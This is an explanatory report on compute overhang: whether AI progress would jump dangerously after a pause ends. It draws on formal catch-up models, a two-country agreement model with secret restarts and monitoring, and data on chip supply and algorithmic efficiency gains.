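# Would AI Progress Jump Dangerously When a Pause Ends? The Evidence on Compute Overhang

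## What the overhang claim says

Compute overhang is a possible side effect of pausing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). If developers stop improving their strongest models for a time while chips and methods continue to advance, they may quickly recover much of the lost ground once the pause ends. People who make this argument usually add that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on whether the jump would happen and how dangerous it would be.

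The overhang claim predicts that AI progress would jump in the months after a pause ends. Suppose that in January 2027 governments everywhere ban work that would raise the capabilities of the strongest AI models, but let factories keep producing chips. In January 2029 they lift the ban in a single day. The best models are still those of January 2027, but developers have two more years' output of chips, including newer and faster designs. They may also have better methods, if researchers kept looking for them.

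In this debate, a *pause* is any period in which work to raise the capabilities of the strongest models stops or stays under a cap, whether because of a law, an agreement or one company's own choice. *Resumption* is the end of the pause, which may come all at once or in steps.

### Compute, methods and effective compute

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, measured in operations or chips. *Training* is the computation that produces a model. The developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers improve. *Inference* is the computation that runs the finished model when someone gives it a question or task. A ban on new training runs would not restrict inference unless lawmakers included it, so companies could keep selling their existing models.

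Models also improve through *algorithmic progress*, the discovery of methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers often use the term *effective compute* for the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since some reference date. If a company doubles its chips and its methods become four times as efficient, its effective compute grows eightfold.

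Matthew Barnett (2023) wrote in *The possibility of an indefinite pause* that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He also cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months. At those rates, two years would make computation cheaper by a factor of 1.6 to 2 and methods more efficient by a factor of about 6.3, so a fixed budget would buy ten to thirteen times as much effective compute in January 2029 as in January 2027. Most of that gain comes from methods, so if the ban also stopped research on methods, the factor would be two at most. This calculation shows only how the quantities combine, because it leaves out any growth in budgets and uses an uncertain estimate for methods that concerns image recognition.

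A commenter on RobertM's essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gave a much larger estimate, calculating that after a three-year pause the largest training run could use about 32,000 times as much effective compute. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain from chips by a 64-fold gain from methods, and then by eight for rising budgets. Over the same three years, Barnett's rates give a factor of 32 to 45 before any rise in budgets. The commenter's figure for chips assumes three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in three years, each four times better than the last, but the generation used as the model for that fourfold gain took about two years to arrive. The only support the commenter gave for the methods figure was a remark that methods have historically improved faster than hardware.

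### Two meanings of "hardware overhang"

The phrase *hardware overhang* predates the debate about pauses and used to mean something else. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software. Many powerful AIs would then very soon follow the first. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

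That older meaning concerns inference, and this kind of overhang can exist without a pause. A reader commenting on a later AI Impacts post gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which probably took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. If those guesses are right, the chips that trained the model could then run about 1,250 copies of it. The commenter adds that the gap widens as models grow. Tripling a model's size roughly triples the compute needed to run it, but raises the compute needed to train it about ninefold, because developers also use about three times as much data.

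The argument about pauses is mainly about training. In the later post, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman says there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission, especially by scaling up training compute. From here on, this report uses *overhang* in that sense, to mean the gap between the capabilities AI has when a pause ends and those that leading developers could quickly reach with the inputs then available. The older meaning still matters because a developer that trained a much stronger model soon after a pause could probably run many copies of it straight away.

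Another kind of overhang, "product overhang", is the gap between what existing models can do and what people have so far learned to do with them. The term appears in Tom Reed's summary of an interview about slowing AI. The interviewee used it to argue that a pause need not halt economic growth, which is a separate matter from what happens when the pause ends.

### Full catch-up and the old rate

Stein-Perlman sets out two simplified models as the limits on how much lost ground developers would recover after a pause. In the first, there is an underlying curve of progress, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so every later capability is delayed by the length of the pause.

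If a two-year pause ended in January 2029 and developers caught up fully, the models of, say, 2030 would be almost as capable as they would have been without the pause. If progress instead resumed at the old rate, developers would reach in January 2031 the level they would otherwise have reached in January 2029. Any progress faster than the old rate is *catch-up growth*, whether or not it closes the whole gap.

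The less time developers take to catch up fully after a pause, the faster progress must be. Suppose that progress would have been steady without the pause, that the pause lasts *T* years, and that developers then need *d* years to return to the path they left. In those *d* years they must make *T* + *d* years' worth of progress, because the path also rises while they are catching up. Their average speed is therefore 1 + *T*/*d* times the old one. After a two-year pause, catching up within two years means double the old speed, within six months five times, and within two months thirteen times. The word "overhang" can refer to any of these very different events.

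Stein-Perlman graphs the possibilities with time on the horizontal axis and either capabilities or the size of the largest training run on the vertical axis. All the lines rise together until the pause begins. The line for a world without a pause keeps rising, while the others go flat. When the pause ends, one of the flat lines rises steeply until it nearly rejoins the unpaused line. Another resumes its old slope and never catches up, and a line for partial catch-up runs between them.

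Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between full catch-up after a pause and progress resuming at the old rate, but he does not know where. To settle it, he asks how much weaker the result would have been if somebody had carried out a training run of GPT-4's size in 2018. If only a little weaker, then compute matters most, and developers who skipped a few years could make them up by using more chips. If far weaker, then the intervening years of practice and research mattered, and a pause that interrupted them would cause a delay that more spending could not quickly remove. Stein-Perlman leans somewhat against full catch-up, because AI progress speeds up further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talent and data, and by providing tools for research. The answer also matters to a company that pauses alone, because with full catch-up it gets back to where it would have been,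 while at the old rate it loses its lead over rivals.

### The four premises

The overhang claim rests on four premises:

1. Inputs build up during the pause: more and better chips, and perhaps better methods.
2. Developers can turn those inputs into more capable models quickly.
3. The pause ends abruptly.
4. Faster progress is more dangerous than slower progress over the same range of capabilities.

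The overhang argument needs all of its assumptions to hold, and people who disagree about it are often disputing different ones. RobertM disputes both the build-up during a pause and the speed of catching up afterward. He argues that with the largest training runs on hold, AI companies would want fewer chips, chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the remaining work would also have to happen in sequence, so parts of the gap might take nearly as long to cross after a pause as without one. Commenters replied that demand for running existing models would keep chip factories busy, and that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs while other research continued.

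The overhang claim's assumption that a pause ends abruptly gets less attention than it deserves. Stein-Perlman points out that if a cap on training compute holds indefinitely and nobody evades it, the overhang does not matter, because nobody can use it. He notes that a cap might end suddenly if it expires on a set date without renewal, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at a rival's progress. Raising the cap gradually would avoid much of the problem. Barnett adds that because anyone can foresee a jump after a long pause, governments may hesitate to end one, or may end it only very slowly. A large build-up would then make an abrupt ending less likely, but the pause would last much longer than anyone planned.

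People usually call such a jump dangerous because it would give researchers less time to study each new level of capability and society less time to get used to it.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't prove that a pause does net harm. RobertM separates the claim that a pause makes things worse on balance from the weaker claim that it helps less than it seems to. A pause followed by fast catch-up could still be worth having if people used the time well. To show net harm, a critic has to argue that the rush afterwards would do more harm than the pause did good.

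### Who has made the claim, and who doubts it

In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum debated the idea for a week. Nora Belrose argued that a realistic pause would not cover hardware research, and that lifting it all at once would cause a rapid and fairly discontinuous rise in capabilities. She doubted that a gradual phase-out would fully solve the problem, or that politics would produce a careful one. In the same debate, Barnett thought capabilities could jump "almost overnight", with a larger jump after a longer pause, though his main concern was a ban that never ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included an overhang of compute or algorithms in a 2026 list of ways a pause could backfire. He does not reject every pause, and thinks a short one could be most useful after developers have built very capable systems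 but before they have fully scaled them up.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger considers a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on AI capabilities progress that is then lifted completely. He looked for precedents for overhang in other technologies and found no good ones. He thinks overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all. In an essay written in August 2023, RobertM doubts that developers could use up a meaningful overhang within months. He thinks the argument that a pause would do net harm requires roughly that speed.

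### Why the question became practical in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

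More specific proposals followed, and they differ in how much overhang they would probably create. A week after the statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models as the first of four options. They suggest the government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Companies would then keep earning money and presumably keep buying chips, which is close to ideal for building up an overhang. They treat the pause as a stopgap until rules that would let training resume are ready.

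Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers slowing down to stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He has nonetheless proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to an Axios report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). At the nine-month halving time that Barnett cited, methods would become only about a sixth to a quarter more efficient during that wait. The gain could be larger now, since Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026.

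In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes more sharply between pausing and pacing. He considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing how fast development goes. Yet pacing can leave an overhang too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI itself, by a year. In their worked example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and moves most of the difference to serving customers. Because the company keeps its chips, it could more than triple its research compute without buying more if the cap were suddenly lifted.

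## Formal models of how fast AI would advance after a pause

AI Impacts did not settle where progress after a pause would fall between full catch-up and the old rate. A formal model can give an answer, but that answer depends on explicit assumptions about how compute affects progress.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has published one formal model of how fast AI would advance after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is mainly about how a regulator could limit both the danger of AI development and the time lost to safety rules. Gan also derives an exact formula for what happens when an AI company pauses its research while its stock of compute keeps growing.

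The model covers only the *takeoff period*, the time AI takes to go from automating AI engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work. Gan takes both milestones from Lifland and colleagues, whose median forecasts for the first range from 2027 to 2030. In the examples below, the pause begins the day AI reaches the first milestone.

### How compute becomes capability

Compute grows exponentially in the model:

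K(t) = K₀ · exp(Gt)

Here *t* is the number of months since the takeoff period began, K₀ is the company's compute at that point, and *G* is the growth rate, which Gan sets so that compute doubles every six months.

Capability is an index *F* that runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

The term *xK* is the compute the company spends on capability research. In Gan's scenario the share *x* is one half, with 5% of compute going to safety research and 45% to customers. The exponent ε, the *research elasticity*, measures how strongly the speed of AI research responds to research compute. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed.

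The remaining term, φ(F), is the research productivity of a model of capability *F*. It represents AI speeding up AI research. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

Without a pause, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, again following Lifland and colleagues. Research speed rises about 28-fold over that time, because eightfold growth in compute multiplies it by 2.8 and better models multiply it by ten. As a result, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and only three to cover the second.

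### The catch-up formula

Rearranging the second equation puts all the capability terms on one side and all the compute and time terms on the other. Reaching a given milestone therefore takes a fixed amount of accumulated research effort, no matter when the company does the work.

Let *g* be the elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of compute. This is the rate at which the company's research capacity grows, and with Gan's inputs that capacity doubles every 12 months. Without a pause, the effort accumulated by month *t* is proportional to exp(gt) − 1. If the company pauses for the first *d* months, it accumulates nothing until month *d*, and by month *t* it has accumulated an amount proportional to exp(gt) − exp(gd). Each milestone needs the same effort on both paths, so

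exp(g · t_paused) = exp(g · t_full) + exp(g · d) − 1

where t_full is the month in which the company would have reached the milestone without a pause, and t_paused is the month in which it reaches it with one. Both count from the start of the pause.

For a 12-month pause, research capacity doubles in 12 months and grows by a factor of 2.83 in 18, so the right-hand side is 2.83 + 2 − 1, or 3.83. Capacity reaches 3.83 times its starting level in month 23.2, so the takeoff lasts 11.2 months after the pause ends, compared with 18 months without a pause.

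The figures below are worked out from Gan's formula and inputs in the same way.

| Pause at the start | Compute at restart, against the start | Research speed at restart, against the start | Takeoff period after the pause | Time for the second half of the index | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 18 months | 2.9 months | none |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
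| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 8 times | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 60 months | 1,024 times | 32 times | 1.0 months | 0.2 months | 43.0 months |

Each milestone after the pause takes less time because the company does the same research with more compute than it would have had at that stage without the pause. The advantage is greatest at the restart. After a 24-month pause, the company restarts at four times the speed it would have had without one. By the last milestone, it is only about twice as fast as an unpaused company at the same capability, because the unpaused company's compute would also have grown by then.

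The formula does not include the assumed tenfold gain from better models, because a company that has paused passes through the same models as one that has not and gets the same help from each. How much AI speeds up AI research therefore affects the result only through how long the takeoff would have taken without a pause, which is 18 months.

These results fall between full catch-up and a return to the old rate of progress. The company makes up a smaller share of the delay as the pause gets longer, recovering more than half of a 12-month pause but less than a third of a 60-month one, because it can never save more than the 18 months the takeoff would have lasted. In this model, a pause always delays the most capable AI.

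But the extra time comes while the best model is still the one from before the pause, and AI then moves through the later stages much faster. After a five-year pause, it covers the second half of the index in about a week instead of three months. The pause would be a success for someone who wants more time before very capable AI exists, but not for someone who wants more time to study each new level of capability.

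If the company pauses for a year partway through the takeoff period, with six months left, it finishes about 3.3 months after restarting.

The jump also requires the company to put its usual share of compute into research as soon as it restarts. Gan shows that the company can instead repeat the original path at its original pace by using a smaller share. After a 12-month pause, it would need only an eighth of its compute instead of half. A government could therefore prevent the jump by capping that share, if it could enforce the cap. Preventing the jump this way gets harder as compute accumulates. After 60 months, a company could run the original 18-month takeoff on about 1/2,000 of its compute, so even a small breach of the cap would speed up the takeoff.

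### How much depends on the inputs

For a given pause, the formula's result depends on *g* and on how long the takeoff would last without a pause. With an elasticity of one quarter, doubling the speed of research takes 16 times the compute. If the takeoff would still last 18 months without a pause, it lasts about 10.2 months after a 24-month pause and 3.9 months after a 60-month one. Because *g* is the product of the elasticity and the growth rate of compute, the results are the same if the elasticity stays at one half but compute doubles only once a year.

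If compute stops growing during the pause, there is no jump. The company restarts with the compute it had when it stopped, and the takeoff again lasts 18 months. Gan also assumes no growth elsewhere in the paper, in a calculation about safety research. If compute grows at half its usual rate during a 24-month pause, the company restarts with four times as much compute as it had when it stopped, and the takeoff lasts 11.2 months, the same as after a 12-month pause at the usual rate.

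The takeoff after a five-year pause could last one month, four months or eighteen months, depending on two disputed numbers. The formula is exact, but it doesn't determine which of these durations is right.

The length of the takeoff without a pause is just as uncertain. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they were highly uncertain about it and gave 18 months "for the sake of example". Gan recalculates the main results with a 36-month takeoff, and the formula then gives a takeoff of about 26 months after a 12-month pause and 3.4 months after a 60-month one. Gan also cites published forecasts from the AI Futures Model, which comes from the same group as the 18-month figure. The median forecasts for the length of the takeoff range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

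Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates, so the table shows what follows from one set of assumptions and is not a forecast.

### Why a secret restart becomes harder to answer

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, applies the same reasoning to an agreement between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop research that would raise capabilities, so the gap between their best models stays the same. Gan asks how long the country behind would need to catch up if it secretly restarted while the leader kept to the agreement.

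The follower advances by doing its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls *diffusion*. Gan assumes that diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Gan chose these values so that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had just stopped. That matches the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

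The later a follower breaks the agreement, the more compute it has for its own research. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. An inspector comparing the two countries' best models would see no change during those two years.

The follower's catch-up time would fall more steeply without diffusion, because diffusion does not speed up as compute grows. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.2 months after two years.

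The leader has to discover the restart and respond before the follower catches up. Suppose the follower secretly restarts a year into the agreement and inspectors discover this ten months later. By then the follower has already overtaken the leader, though ten months would have been soon enough if the follower had restarted at the beginning of the pause.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the paper's example, the follower complies if it faces about a 32% chance of being caught in time. Two years into the pause, inspectors have half as long to catch it, so they must find violations about twice as fast to keep that chance the same. After month 18.9, monitoring costs each country more than the country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If compute doubles every three months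 instead of six, the point comes earlier, at month 10.9.

These dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The shrinking response time is a firmer result, since it holds whenever the follower's compute keeps growing while neither country's models improve. Gan finds it in every variation that gives the leader any time to respond.

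A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly restarts on the first day of a 36-month pause passes the stationary leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The build-up of compute that speeds up the follower also gives the leader 64 times its original compute by the end of the pause, so the leader needs only 3.6 months to finish. A secret restart is then dangerous mainly if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it before either side finishes.

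### Other models of takeoff and restart

The AI Futures Model treats the research process in more detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that it tracks how well AI can write code for experiments and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

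In the model's fastest takeoffs, improving taste alone can make each doubling of AI capabilities arrive sooner than the last, without any extra compute. In other runs the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after compute has grown further. Extra chips from a pause would probably make the most difference in those slower runs, because they are short of compute. In Gan's formula, by contrast, extra compute speeds up research by the same proportion whatever else is holding it back.

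Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to pause together in 2035 and restart in 2040, and "dry tinder" is the compute and software that would accumulate in the meantime. If a shortage of compute would have prevented a runaway acceleration in AI research without the agreement, the build-up could cause one.

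Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote Plan A, also warn that chips kept out of capabilities research by an international agreement could make takeoff very fast if the agreement broke down. They used the AI Futures Model to project how limits on research compute would slow progress, but they don't estimate how fast takeoff would be after a restart.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its makers say that only some rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight. If compute and methods keep improving at current rates, the simpler model's median date for AI to do more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste.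 Large accelerations therefore do not depend on those two assumptions from the longer model. But a pause might interrupt the improvement in compute or methods that the forecast assumes.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* presents an older, rougher model in which capability depends on spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has limited room to grow, and takeoff begins when the three together reach a fixed level. If a pause holds back software while hardware and spending continue to rise, developers reach that level with more hardware and cruder software. More software improvements then remain to be found when AI can find them quickly.

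The larger computers also matter because they can run more copies of a newly trained model as researchers. The main test varies spending, which the author expects to have an effect similar to a pause on software. If developers use up the available room for spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten per year. Without the effect of the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author set several parameters arbitrarily, including a hundredfold increase in the pace of improvement once takeoff begins, and calls the results illustrative. They show a possible mechanism but provide little evidence of its size.

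That mechanism complicates the idea that a ban on research into methods would shrink the overhang. The ban would leave developers with fewer new methods to use when the pause ends, but it would also leave more for AI to discover afterwards. Progress could therefore start more slowly and then accelerate more sharply.

### What the models leave out

Gan's model lets capability rise smoothly at whatever speed the formula gives, but real developers have to train one model, learn from it and then train the next. In the model, the whole takeoff period lasts 29 days after a five-year pause. If training a single strong model takes two months, a takeoff that fast is impossible, however many chips the company has. Adding a minimum training time would hardly change the result for a one-year pause, but would change it a great deal for a five-year one.

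The need to learn by doing would also slow the restart. In the formula, a company that has not trained a stronger model for three years can immediately make full use of 64 times its old compute. In practice, engineers would have to learn to manage much larger training runs, and some of the people who knew how to manage the old ones might have left.

Data shortages would probably also slow progress after a pause. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with methods, and its co-author Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the predicted dates somewhat later. Companies could partly offset this by preparing data during the pause. Lifland and colleagues name such stockpiling as one of the biggest weaknesses of a pause that forces companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Another is that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing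 models.

Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules. If companies bought fewer chips during a pause, as RobertM expects, the jump would be smaller.

Other omissions make Gan's model understate how fast AI would advance after a pause. The model has no separate stock of methods, so research doesn't become more productive during the pause. If researchers found methods during a 24-month pause that doubled the speed of research at any given level of capability and compute, the takeoff would last 3.6 months instead of 6.5, the same as after a 36-month pause without new methods. A company could also move compute from customers to research when it restarts. Raising the research share from 50% to 80% would make research about a quarter faster.

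Under Plan A, as *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Banned algorithms could therefore accumulate publicly, and a country or company that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost at once. More companies and countries would also gain enough compute and software to do this during the 2030s, whereas Gan's calculation of the restart follows a single company.

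## How much compute and know-how would build up during a pause

Gan's model assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months whether or not research has stopped, and the jump it predicts after a long pause depends heavily on that assumption. The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. How much of that supply one developer could use on the day a pause ends is a separate question. So is how much methods would improve during the pause, which is much harder to measure.

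### Chips sold, chips installed and the largest training run

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

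Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's rated speed and expresses the total in units of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Most estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, but an error of the same factor every year would not change the growth rate.

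Chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running in data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five leading developers together used about 6 million, based on the sum of the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI probably had the most, about 1.7 million.

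The leading companies' compute is growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, the pace Gan assumes, and Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The companies are outpacing the total by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't last long. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Within five years they hold about four-fifths of it. After that they can grow little faster than the total, so the world's growth rate is the better guide for a long pause.

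The compute used in the largest single training runs has grown faster still, about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Developers reached that size by using more and better chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and growth may slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

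Existing hardware could support a much larger training run than Grok 4's. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it trained one model for 100 days at 15% to 35% of its rated speed, the run would use about four to nine times as much compute as Grok 4's. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so some may already have done runs that large. If they haven't, part of the overhang exists before any pause begins.

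Companies could also draw on the compute they use for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of the models it released. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A company in a hurry after a pause could move some of that compute into one very large run, but it would give up experiments that help it decide how to do the run.

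Capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw compute rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the agent figure uses an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as speed. This is only one year of data, but it suggests that a developer who trained a stronger model soon after a pause could run more copies of it than the growth in compute alone would imply.

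### What a pause would do to chip supply

Growth in the supply of compute comes partly from better chips and partly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates from the sales and prices of 24 kinds of chip that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the average rate, performance per dollar would grow 2.2-fold in two years.

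Growth of 2.5-fold a year also requires spending to rise by about 70% a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at about that rate, according to Epoch AI. Spending is the part of this growth that a pause would disrupt most quickly.

RobertM objected that a pause would cut demand for chips and investment in making them. He took the chip shortage of 2023 as a sign that manufacturers were cautious. If they held back during a boom, they would hold back more once their largest customers cut orders. Heninger's view that AI progress would probably resume no faster than before also fits better with a small build-up than a large one.

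Figures for 2025 support the commenters' reply that running existing models would keep chip factories busy during a pause, at least at first. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers that year, according to Epoch AI. If the other four leading developers did the same, research at all five used the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, or a fifth to a quarter of the AI chips then running. A complete ban on that research would then have freed less computing power than chipmakers sold in the last quarter of 2025 alone, which was equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Other buyers also wanted more chips, since the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. A cap on only the largest training runs would free far fewer chips than a complete ban.

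But chip orders depend on what buyers expect, and developers order many of their chips for models that don't exist yet. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. At five of the largest spenders, including Microsoft and Amazon, capital spending was on course to exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, companies need savings, loans or new investors to keep increasing their spending, and lenders and investors might react to a pause faster than customers would.

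Confidence can fall quickly even without a pause, as it did in November 2026. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) describe a market crash that wiped out about $3 trillion, which they attribute mainly to doubts that revenue will justify the investment. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

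The same article partly supports the other side. MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and they expect slower construction to push developers from training toward inference. If they are right, chipmakers would lose little of their present business in a freeze on new models. But they report that companies are becoming more careful about how much AI their employees use, so demand for existing models might not keep growing either.

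Construction times would delay any fall in compute supply. A gigawatt data center, about the size of today's largest, takes roughly two years to build, so most such sites that opened during a two-year pause would already have been under construction when it began. Their owners could leave them partly empty but would have little reason to while chips are scarce.

Even flat sales would add a lot of compute, because a year's sales are large compared with the existing stock. If chipmakers had kept selling 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter after 2025, the total sold would have risen from 20 million to 52 million in two years, a factor of 2.6. If sales had immediately fallen by half, the total would still have grown 1.8-fold over the same period. RobertM's objection gives good reason to expect a smaller build-up, but only a near-halt in deliveries would prevent one.

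Over a five-year pause, lower investment would matter much more. Present growth could hardly last that long anyway, because annual spending would have to rise about 14-fold, to around $14 trillion. The thousandfold rise in compute that Gan's inputs give for such a pause is therefore implausible.

The effect on talent is harder to judge. RobertM expects fewer people to enter the field during a pause, but offers no data. One commenter replied, also without data, that a pause would deter people only if it lasted at least five years and they expected it to continue.

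### How fast methods improve

Researchers can count chips, but they have to infer progress in methods from released models. They usually do this by estimating how much less training compute is needed each year to reach the same capability.

One way to estimate how fast compute requirements fall is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, release date and performance across many AI models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023, concentrating on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

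That became the standard figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold a year from a 2024 study. Several newer estimates are higher:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about sixfold from its main method. Direct comparisons between models give a median of tenfold, but they range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes that method as quite unreliable.
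- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews these estimates and settles on a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. The author, who worked on the 2024 study, adds that the guess might change from day to day.

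The estimates differ partly because the data are limited. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon become too capable for the tests that researchers use to compare them. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one pair would imply that methods improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, every year.

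The statistical models have a different weakness. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower, according to a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill.

Researchers also count different things as methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that algorithms improve about threefold a year, but it measures the cost of running models, not training them. Estimates for training often include gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared old and new ways of building models, using both old and new collections of text. On what they call a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

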